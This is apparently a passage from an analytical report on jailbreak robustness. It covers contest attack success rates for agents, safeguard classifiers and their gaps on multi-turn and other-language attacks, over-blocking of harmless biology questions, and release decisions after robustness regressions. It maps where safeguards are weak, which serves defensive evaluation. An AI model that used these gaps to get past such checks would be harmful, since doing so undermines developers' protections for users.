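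Agents, which act through tools, show similar differences. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, 2.51% of attacks succeeded in coding, 3.13% when models operated a computer through its screen, and 4.82% in other tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training data. But the harmful actions also differed between settings, so we can't tell from the contest how much that resemblance mattered.

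### What safeguard classifiers hide and what they cost

A safeguard classifier can make a product much more robust without changing the model. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that reads Mistral 7B's internal activity and blocks suspicious prompts. It stopped at least 96% of previously successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. Applying the filter's results to the original success rates lowers the average attack success rate against Mistral from 61.9% to about 7%. Mistral, one of the least robust models in the study, would then look safer than o1-mini, although the model itself is as easy to break as before.

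The filter stopped only 32% of the successful multi-turn attacks and 20% of those in other languages. A new release could therefore lose protection if the developer adds support for another language or longer conversations without updating the filter.

Classifiers also tend to cover only the most dangerous subjects. SecurityWeek reports that a well-known jailbreaker obtained information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems because it had not bypassed the core safeguards. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model can be well protected against its most dangerous uses and much less protected against others.

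The main drawback is that classifiers block harmless requests. In its description of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In a post on biology safeguards, Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. It accepted the many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

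Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model, though Fable 5 later answered it normally.

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 biology questions are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful questions and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked questions are harmless. This gives the developer good reason to loosen the classifier in a later release. Doing so would expose any weakness in the underlying model, even if the model hasn't changed.

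FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol likewise describe the products with their safeguards, not the models alone.

### Release decisions after a regression

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers usually assess a new model's safeguards by comparing it with its predecessor. OpenAI's system cards compare scores for disallowed content and usually for jailbreaks, while Google's Flash cards compare policy violations and needless refusals but not jailbreak resistance. A model can look good beside a weak predecessor and still be far less robust than its competitors.

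None of the regressions described earlier stopped a release. The developers promised to investigate, relied on other safeguards, or concluded that the losses were mostly minor or false alarms. OpenAI did withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but only after launch and because of sycophancy.

FAR.AI mentions one developer that delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards. The developer was concerned about what the new model could do, so this isn't evidence that a fall in robustness delayed a release. Published system cards can't show how often falls in robustness delay releases, because a developer may never publish a card for a model it abandons after testing.

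Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, proposes a more formal approach after testing 15 closed models. Developers would publish success rates for each family of attacks with every release, and hold back a model that does worse than its predecessor on the most important attack methods and types of content. Such a rule needs large tests. A developer needs about 1,050 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 5% to 8%.

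Some checks take much less work. For example, before releasing a new model, a developer can rerun every public jailbreak that worked on the old one. The attack that carried over from DeepSeek-V3.2 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro took FAR.AI about 15 minutes.
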